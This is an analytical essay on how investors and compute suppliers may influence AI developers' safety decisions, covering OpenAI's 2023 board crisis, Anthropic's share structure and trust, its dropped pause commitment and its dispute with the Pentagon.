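The board said it dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, and the directors have mostly kept to that explanation. In a video deposition, Toner cited Altman's "honesty and candor", his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes, and complaints from two members of his management team, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. In 2024 she had rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened the board (Fortune, 2024). Lightcap told staff at the time that the decision had nothing to do with safety practices, but he wasn't a director and had learned of it only the day before.

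In his report, Sutskever also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Sutskever made the same accusation about GPT-4 Turbo in his memo, but he testified that he had heard it only from Murati, had not asked the lawyer concerned, and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

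McCauley said the directors doubted that they could trust what Altman told them, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A board that depends on its chief executive for information can't judge whether a model is safe to release if it doesn't believe him. On this account, the directors were protecting their ability to make safety decisions later. They weren't trying to stop a particular model, and Microsoft did not overturn a decision to delay one.

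### Two ways to read the reversal

Some people think that in November 2023 OpenAI's backers overrode a board that existed to keep AI safe. The directors had no duty to maximise profit, and they used their most important power, which was to replace the chief executive. Within five days Microsoft had offered to hire the company's staff, other investors had consulted lawyers, and Microsoft's executives were discussing who should sit on the next board. Shear, who wanted to slow AI down, had left. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

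The other reading is that the directors lost the support of the people they needed. They could fire Altman but couldn't make 700 people work for his successor. Their interim chief executive and Sutskever both turned against them. No investor removed them, and they could legally have kept their seats and let everyone leave. Nadella's testimony fits this reading. According to The American Bazaar, he said he had feared that OpenAI's whole staff would "leave en masse", which would have hurt both companies.

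The second reading explains more of what happened, because the employees' revolt began before Microsoft's offer and the board had given its supporters little to defend. But it understates Microsoft's role. If Nadella had announced on Sunday night that Microsoft would work with Shear and would not hire anyone who resigned, Altman's supporters would have needed another employer with enough compute for all of them, and few companies had it. Many would probably have waited to see what Shear did, and the board would have had a reasonable chance of surviving. Microsoft could affect the outcome without threatening OpenAI, by choosing which side to supply.

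## Share structures, multiple suppliers and other protections

OpenAI's directors controlled every vote in November 2023 but still had to reinstate Sam Altman, because they couldn't run the company without its staff. Anthropic's voting rules keep its backers out of board elections. Anthropic also buys compute from several companies, some of which now need its business. Voting rules protect a developer from a shareholder revolt but not from a chip shortage, so its voting rules and its compute supply have to be judged separately.

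### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Anthropic set out their rights in its S-1 in October 2026.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
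| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote decides shareholder proposals and elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders' single share carries a majority of that vote, and new stock can't dilute it. Public investors have almost no control unless most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, in which case the founders' share follows the split among Class A holders.

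*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the share sale and Google owned 13.4%. Each stake is far larger than any one founder's, but both are entirely in Class N shares. Delaware law would give Class N holders a vote on some matters, such as a charter change that made the terms of their shares worse. Court documents that the New York Times obtained in 2025 showed that Google had already agreed to own at most 15% of Anthropic, with no votes, no board seat and no right to send a board observer.

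Shareholders who dislike a company's decisions can normally vote for new directors or sell to someone who will. Anthropic's backers can't vote for new directors, and a buyer of their shares couldn't outvote the founders. But these voting rules don't govern what backers do with their own chips and money. Suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing, which deliveries trigger payments, and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them as pressure.

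The backers' shares could gain voting power later. Class N shares become voting Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company. The board would then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A buyer of Amazon's stake would probably need more than one annual election to win even the seats that the trust doesn't choose.

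### Anthropic's case for the design

A public benefit corporation's directors may give up some profit for the public good, but nobody outside the company makes sure that they do. Anthropic created the trust for this reason, arguing that the corporate form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". The trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, meaning the trustees manage it to achieve a purpose, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic adds that the trustees own none of its stock and don't share in its profits.

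According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the trustees also get advance notice of certain major steps, including handing over a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The notice presumably gives them time to act through the directors they chose.

Anthropic defends the founders' share by calling the seven of them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. The company also warned investors that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term.

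A backer that wanted faster releases would therefore have to persuade trustees who have no money at stake or founders whom it can't vote out. Each founder does have a financial stake of about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83. They have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

### Weak points in the trust

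The trust has power over who sits on the board but cannot order Anthropic to delay a model. Under the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They can advise and can replace directors, but Anthropic could release a model before they had done so. It is also unclear whether executives must ask the board before releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law school programme on AI at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement that they do, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

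The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. One of its four board seats fell vacant in May 2026, and the trust had not filled it when loops wrote in early October. At that point, the trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors and shareholders the other three. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei would have broken a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

Existing trustees choose new ones, and the founders helped to select the first group. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the board committee that receives advance notice of new trustees. All this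 raises doubts about whether the trust would stand up to Anthropic's managers, who would feel a backer's pressure first, but it doesn't give Amazon or Google any influence over the trust.

Mowshowitz's more serious criticism was that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist.

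loops, reading the charter that Anthropic adopted in September, found nothing that would let shareholders override the trust without its consent. Any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. Anthropic planned to create the employees' Class E shares only when it went public, so both writers may be right about the document they read. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure would take substantial agreement from several parties.

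Backers would still have no vote if founders and employees overrode the trust. But employees did more than anyone else to defeat OpenAI's board, when many of them expected to make millions from a share sale. Employees who own Anthropic stock can now see its price every day, and a long pause could cost them a lot. If they can help overrule the trust, a backer that made the pause more expensive might win their support without asking for it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

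### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit has stronger formal powers than Anthropic's trust. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, although it owns only 26% of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

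In ordinary cases, though, Sam Altman or a designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release, with advice from an internal group. The committee would have to notice a problem and then overrule the chief executive. Outsiders would have trouble judging whether it does this well. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

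Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where Aprill thought it would be "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation also has a stake in the company, which adds to that temptation. The stake is worth about $220 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, and a long delay that reduced the valuation would leave less money for charity.

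OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

These rules would not have stopped Microsoft's hiring offer in 2023. If the foundation removed Altman again, his supporters could still look for another employer with enough chips. Anthropic would have the same weakness if its founders and its trust disagreed. But if they agreed on a pause, a backer would find it harder to recruit an ally inside the company than Microsoft did.

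### Several clouds and several kinds of chip

Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Forlini reports that the company spent years building software that assigns each piece of work to a suitable chip at one of its cloud providers. The software makes Anthropic's work easier to move, so the company has less to fear if one provider threatens to leave, but moving the work still requires another provider with room for it.

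Suppose a developer rents 25 units of compute from each of four suppliers. It uses 60 of the 100 units to serve customers and 40 to train new models, with the same split at every supplier. Then one supplier leaves.

| Invented case | Units serving customers | Units training models |
|---|---|---|
| Before the supplier leaves | 60 | 40 |
| Models can move, and the others have 25 units to spare | 60 | 40 |
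| Models can move, but nobody has spare capacity | 60 | 15 |
| Models can't move | 45 | 30 |

If the models can move but nobody has spare capacity, the developer must cut training by more than 60% to protect its customers. If the models can't move, it loses a quarter of its service to customers, even if other suppliers have spare capacity. Even if the models can move and capacity is available, the developer would probably pay more, because the remaining suppliers would know it had lost a supplier.

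Anthropic is probably closest to the case where a developer can move its models but has no spare capacity to move them to. It can shift work between chips, but compute is scarce, and all its suppliers could be short at once. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design, so a problem at its factories would affect several of Anthropic's cloud providers. Anthropic also told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs".

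Anthropic doesn't divide its spending evenly either. At the full rent, it will pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, slightly more than the combined average annual minimums it owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It probably buys more than the minimum from those three, but replacing a supplier of SpaceX's size quickly would still be hard.

Using several suppliers does not reduce the pressure from fixed bills and may add to it, because each new provider also wants a commitment to pay.

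### Data centres of its own

Anthropic also plans to rely less on companies that compete with it. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the compute inside. It began signing these agreements around the end of September 2026. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

A dedicated data centre removes one of the less visible forms of pressure. Google can give the next batch of chips in a Google building to its own researchers, but a landlord that trains no models has no such use for them. Grossman and Hart's reasoning about ownership implies that Anthropic will have more say in a site that serves only Anthropic, though its partners will still run it.

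Some of Anthropic's dependence moves to the companies that supply and finance the equipment. Broadcom, which already supplies equipment to Anthropic and offers to finance the rent, also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November. Unlike Google, Broadcom has no chatbot that would benefit from a delay at Anthropic. But if it finances the rent, it will want to be repaid, and it would have good reason to ask questions if Anthropic stopped releasing models. The new sites will also take time to build, so they can't protect Anthropic if SpaceX gives notice early in 2027.

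### Money the backers have already paid

A backer can't withhold money it has already paid. When Anthropic's share sale closed on 20 November, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought $26.0 billion of Class N stock alongside it, according to Anthropic (2026). Some of this was money Anthropic would otherwise have had to wait for. Google's purchase of about $10 billion counted towards the $20 billion it had conditionally promised, so only $10 billion still depends on conditions. AMD had tied an investment of up to $5 billion to the delivery and use of its chips, and it paid $2.5 billion of that in the sale of Class N stock.

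Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the public and private sales after fees. With the money it held at the end of September, it would have about $249 billion, $38 billion more than without the extra shares and private purchases. In the worst of the two-year pauses worked out earlier, Anthropic would finish with about $53 billion instead of $15 billion. That is enough for almost two more quarters of compute bills.

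Cash may be the most useful of these protections against a demand about safety, because Anthropic can spend it without anyone's approval. It gives the company time, but if Amazon and Google had no computing capacity to sell, $249 billion would not produce a data centre by the following month.

### Backers that need the developer

Satya Nadella worried in 2022 that Microsoft would become the next IBM, merely supplying the hardware for AI while OpenAI ended up with the valuable part. In the early 1980s IBM had bought the operating system for its personal computer from Microsoft and let Microsoft sell the software to other manufacturers. Microsoft later earned much of the industry's profit, while IBM became one of many companies making similar machines.

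A backer with that fear has to be careful not to drive a developer away, which protected OpenAI to some extent. But Microsoft also had a reason to depend less on OpenAI, and it has done so through their later contracts and its investment in Anthropic. A backer may need a developer less in five years than it does now.

SpaceX depends heavily on one customer, reportedly Anthropic, for revenue. That customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If that was about $5.0 billion, SpaceX's other revenue was roughly $9.5 billion. If that other revenue stayed the same and Anthropic paid the full rent of $9.3 billion a quarter, Anthropic would provide almost half of SpaceX's revenue.

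SpaceX would therefore have to be confident of finding another tenant before ending the lease over a safety disagreement. This protects Anthropic well when computing capacity is plentiful, but poorly when it is scarce and another tenant would be easy to find.

Amazon and Google have a different reason to be careful, because they own large stakes in Anthropic. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported as expected before the sale, Amazon's stake would be worth about $220 billion and Google's about $200 billion. If a dispute cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, Amazon would lose about $22 billion on paper, twice the average annual minimum Anthropic pays it for compute.

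Their stakes make them less likely to cut off Anthropic's supply but more likely to object to a pause. A delay that reduced the share price by 10% would cost Amazon the same $22 billion, so Amazon would have a strong motive to ask for an earlier release, though not to enforce the request by damaging Anthropic. It would probably start by asking over the phone, which voting rules don't prevent.

### What competition authorities have done

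Competition authorities could limit the pressure by banning exclusivity or requiring a backer to sell its shares. So far they have mostly studied the partnerships. When the FTC published a staff study in January 2025, its two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported releasing the factual findings but dissented from the discussion of possible harm to competition, which they considered too speculative. Ferguson warned against rushing to regulate AI, though he also wanted the agency to watch for large companies using partnerships to control potential rivals. He became the FTC's chairman a few days later.

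The objection was reasonable because the staff's evidence was narrow. But much of the harm the staff described would be hard to observe until a developer had already lost its alternatives. An agency that waits for proof of a threat may wait a long time, because a developer that gives in has little reason to complain.

Britain's CMA examined the facts more closely but ordered no changes. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. It had already closed its Amazon inquiry because Anthropic was too small in Britain for the merger rules to apply, and its Google inquiry because Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. These were merger decisions, so they did not address the ordinary terms of compute contracts. In July 2025 a CMA panel that had studied the whole cloud market recommended that the CMA consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft, partly because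 customers found it hard to switch providers.

From January 2027, the European Union's Data Act, as passed in 2023, forbids cloud companies from charging customers for moving to another provider. This would help a developer with very large datasets, but it wouldn't shorten the engineering work of moving or cancel a promise to buy $110 billion of compute.

### The proposal to make Google sell

The US Justice Department came closest to separating a developer from one of its backers. In August 2024, a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. That November, the department proposed that Google sell its investments in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic, so that it could not use them to control a technology that might replace search.

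Anthropic opposed the idea, telling the court that losing Google's investment would give an advantage to OpenAI and Microsoft. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, saying that a ban on such investments could have "unintended consequences" for AI. It asked instead that Google notify the government of future ones. Google has kept its stake and has since added to it.

Anthropic's objection was plausible, though it had an obvious interest in keeping a rich investor. When a young company's largest investors are forced to sell, it becomes harder for the company to raise money, because the sale lowers its share price and discourages other large companies from investing. Anthropic had far less cash in early 2025 than it has now, and escaping one backer's influence could have made it more dependent on Amazon.

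Forcing Google to sell its stake in Anthropic would hurt Anthropic's finances less today, though the stake is worth more than twice what Anthropic raised from public investors in November. Google would also keep much of its leverage, because it would still be Anthropic's supplier, reseller and rival, but it would no longer lose money when Anthropic's shares fell. A rule that guarantees supply during a dispute would probably do more to help a developer refuse its backer's requests than a rule about who owns the stock.

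## Whether backers have changed safety decisions

A backer can have a lot of power over a developer without ever using it to influence a safety decision. A case counts as interference only if the backer wanted a different safety decision and had some means of pressure. The decision must also have shifted toward what the backer wanted, and neither competition nor the developer's own aims can explain the shift. Suppose a cloud provider asks a developer to deliver a model in June, and the developer drops the tests it had planned for July. If a rival released a similar model in May, the developer might have dropped the tests anyway.

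This strict test will miss some real influence. A developer that expects an objection can drop a plan before any backer hears of it, and managers who have faced large compute bills for years may come to see the faster choice as their own. The reversal of November 2023 doesn't pass the test because OpenAI's directors weren't holding back a model, though it did change who would make later safety decisions.

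### Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models. Microsoft says the companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. They applied the process to models including GPT-4.

In 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft tested a version of it on users of its Bing search engine in India. The journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that Microsoft ran the test without waiting for the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Their reporting drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Windows Central wrote that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, but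 it is unclear whether that included the claims about the Indian test.

There is little doubt that the test took place. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the New York Times in 2024. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the tests in India had used any OpenAI model, then acknowledged after the article appeared that some had included results from an early version of GPT-4. OpenAI's advice against the test is less well documented.

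If the New Yorker's account is right, this is the closest any known case comes to a backer changing a safety decision. Microsoft wanted to use the model sooner than the safety process allowed, and it didn't have to threaten anyone because its licence already gave it access. OpenAI didn't change its decision, but Microsoft went ahead anyway, and the effect on people using the model in India was the same as if OpenAI had.

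Microsoft may have hurried because it was competing with Google in search, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI's advice counted for so little. OpenAI could have protested publicly or tried to enforce the joint process. But it relied on Microsoft for compute and was about to receive a $10 billion investment from it, which gave it a reason to avoid a public quarrel. Nobody has produced evidence that this was why OpenAI did neither.

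### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place or pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the pause as part of a system that tied each level of capability to the measures needed to keep its risks acceptable.

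On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with one that contains no such promise. One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't confidently say they were safe, but the results didn't show that they were dangerous either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

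Anthropic was blunter with journalists, telling Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic must publish nonbinding safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. It must also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outside experts will review in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which fits the company's explanation.

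No backer is publicly known to have asked for the change, but the timing gives some reason to suspect investor influence. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion, and investors expected it to sell shares to the public soon. A binding promise to stop would have been hard to explain to them, because compute bills continue during a pause. But Anthropic's models were also getting closer to the thresholds, so the policy was about to become burdensome whoever owned the shares.

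Competition and dependence may not be separate causes, however. A developer with its own chips and a large endowment could fall behind its rivals and survive, but Anthropic needs revenue from customers to pay its suppliers, and it may fear competitors partly for that reason. Google DeepMind offers a rough comparison, because its parent company owns the data centres it uses. Semafor noted that the heads of both Anthropic and DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. If DeepMind reached that conclusion without renting compute from outsiders, rivalry alone may have been enough to end Anthropic's promise.

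### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The year before, Anthropic had reportedly ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. Amodei admitted that the investments would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He believed the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without some of it.

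Whether this was a safety decision depends on how broadly the term is defined. Amodei had long argued that authoritarian governments could use advanced AI to dominate others, and the memo repeated his opposition to building large training centres in the Gulf. He wanted money from investors who would have no say in the company.

Amodei attributed the decision to competition for capital, which explains it well enough. The decision did move towards what the Gulf funds presumably wanted, a stake in a leading developer, but they were not yet backers, and nobody has shown that they pressed for anything.

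The memo is more useful as evidence of how a chief executive thinks about investors' leverage. Amodei warned that the implicit promise of investment in later rounds could give the funds "soft power" and make their other requests harder to resist. Mira Murati had noted a similar pressure at OpenAI in 2022. Anthropic still accepted investment from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund that September, and there is no public evidence that the fund has since asked for a change in safety policy.

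### AI laws that backers opposed

Anthropic has been more willing to disagree with its backers about legislation. In the spring of 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. Amodei argued against it in the New York Times that month. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

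Anthropic then supported SB 53, a California bill that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. That October, Amodei wrote in a statement that he would still prefer a national standard but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose corporate partners include Amazon and Google, opposed the bill.

Amazon and Google could have put pressure on Anthropic, since they were then its two main suppliers of compute. Anthropic's position didn't change, which is some evidence against the idea that backers control what a developer says about safety. The evidence isn't very strong, because SB 53 mostly required Anthropic to do what it was already doing. The bill also put the same duty on OpenAI and the other large developers, though it exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amazon and Google could also lobby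 for themselves, and had little reason to risk a valuable relationship over one developer's position.

Anthropic has also tried to soften legislation. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to remove parts of an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, including the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. It later told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Google, one of Anthropic's backers, opposed the bill, so it would have preferred the weaker version. But Anthropic would also have had to obey the law, so its own interest is enough to explain its request.

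### The Pentagon dispute

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The department gave formal notice of the designation within days.

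#### What the designation meant for the clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the American military, so the scope of the designation mattered to them. Hegseth had said that every government contractor would have to stop using Anthropic's technology in any part of its business. On that reading, Anthropic's largest backers would have had to choose between Claude and their military contracts. Amodei replied that the notice covered only the use of Claude as a "direct part" of work for the department (Fortune, 2026).

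The cloud companies followed the narrower reading. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to everyone except the department, including through its Office and GitHub products, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. Google and Amazon kept Claude on their clouds too. Amazon said it was helping its military customers move to other models.

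The companies had good commercial reasons to keep selling Claude, and the narrower reading let them do so without breaking with the Pentagon. They have not had to choose between selling Claude and keeping their relationship with the Pentagon. The dispute also showed that pressure can start with a government rather than a backer. A government that can't make a developer change its rules may be able to frighten the developer's suppliers, who have more government business to lose.

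#### What investors wanted

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, met Hegseth around this time. When Anthropic came up, Jassy declined to take its side, according to Albergotti (2026), *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*. Amazon had a strong interest in Anthropic's success because Anthropic was the largest user of its Trainium chips, but Jassy also had to consider Amazon's relations with the government. Other investors stayed quiet in public, but one told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked them to, so their silence is poor evidence of disloyalty.

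Anthropic's backers were more active in private. Amodei discussed the dispute with Jassy and other large investors, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors called people they knew in the administration. The investors said they supported the company but wanted a solution. Some were annoyed that Amodei had antagonised officials instead of cultivating them, and one person briefed on the talks called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". A trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote to express concern about the possible designation, without naming Anthropic.

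The six investors who spoke to Mathews (2026) for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* held different views. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but thought the company had to be realistic about America's adversaries, who were pursuing the same capabilities with fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic overall, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't.

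The military contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The larger risk was that ordinary businesses would avoid a supplier the government disliked. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $19 billion a year, and about 80% of it came from businesses. Losing a tenth of that business revenue would have cost the company about $1.5 billion a year, more than seven times the value of the contract.

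Anthropic kept its limits even though some of its backers wanted a settlement and had the means to press for one. That counts against the view that a developer must give in whenever its investors are worried. But the investors were divided, and there is no public sign that any large backer demanded the removal of the two bans or threatened to withhold money or compute. Public opinion also helped Anthropic. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's store, and some investors told Reuters that Amodei couldn't be seen to back down without alienating employees and customers. The risk of losing staff gave Anthropic a reason to hold firm, whereas OpenAI's employees had weakened a board that said little in its own defence.

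Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same week that the dispute over its two limits on military use came to a head. It kept the limits, although some of its investors wished it had handled them differently, and no backer is known to have opposed the promise it dropped. Competition explains both decisions better than the backers' wishes do. A pause would have let rivals get ahead, whereas Anthropic lost a small contract over the limits and gained new customers.

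#### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. Nolan reported that in August 2026 a federal district court largely sided with the company and found that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

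The majority accepted the department's worry that Claude might not work when needed. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped Claude from carrying out tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. The judges held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

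The law lets an agency bar contracts with a supplier, as well as subcontracts that use the supplier's products in work for the agency. The cloud companies had understood the designation in much the same way in March, so the ruling gives them no obvious reason to stop selling Claude to other customers.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the judges would probably grant it. Anthropic has warned its shareholders that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, however the litigation ends. Its backers, as shareholders, would bear part of that cost.

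### Can a dependent developer keep its promises?

Some critics think a developer that needs this much outside money can't make reliable promises about safety. Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made this argument in *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech*, published in MIT Technology Review in December 2023, soon after Altman's return to OpenAI. They argued that almost every AI start-up depends on Microsoft, Amazon or Google for computing, and often for access to customers, so none of them can be truly independent. Kak and West run the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. After the pause commitment ended, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to the institute.

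The end of the commitment also drew criticism from people more sympathetic to Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some now considered every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. Many expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business.

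On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls the company "not a safe AI company". The unusual coalition of signatories includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Oliver Hart, the economist who developed the theory of ownership with Sanford Grossman, also signed. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures.

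The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also say it uses its reputation for safety to court investors and staff, has quietly weakened its pledges, and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety cited Anthropic's dropped pause commitment and its lobbying over safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

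The signatories blame Anthropic's own ambition more than its backers. If they are right, a richer and more independent Anthropic would not necessarily be safer, and might even race harder. Anthropic's S-1 filing gives their view some support. Mowshowitz read it as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to build such AI.

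Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, when a researcher resigned and said it was "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its scaling policy. The tests are a fair answer to a charge of carelessness, but the policy is a weaker answer than it would have been a year earlier because it no longer obliges Anthropic to stop.

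### The case for taking the money

Amodei and Anthropic hold that a developer must be at the frontier to have much influence over how AI develops, and that getting there is too expensive without large backers. The Gulf memo is a plain statement of this view. They argue that safety researchers need to study the most capable models, and that competitors and governments pay little attention to a laboratory that has fallen behind.

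Within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic thinks the voluntary policies helped to shape those rules. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway, since governments were already worried about AI in 2023. But a small laboratory with no commercial product would probably have had less effect.

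The view also depends on backers not interfering in safety decisions. When British regulators examined Anthropic's partnerships in 2024, the company said none of its investors reduced the independence of its governance. The legislation and Pentagon cases fit that claim.

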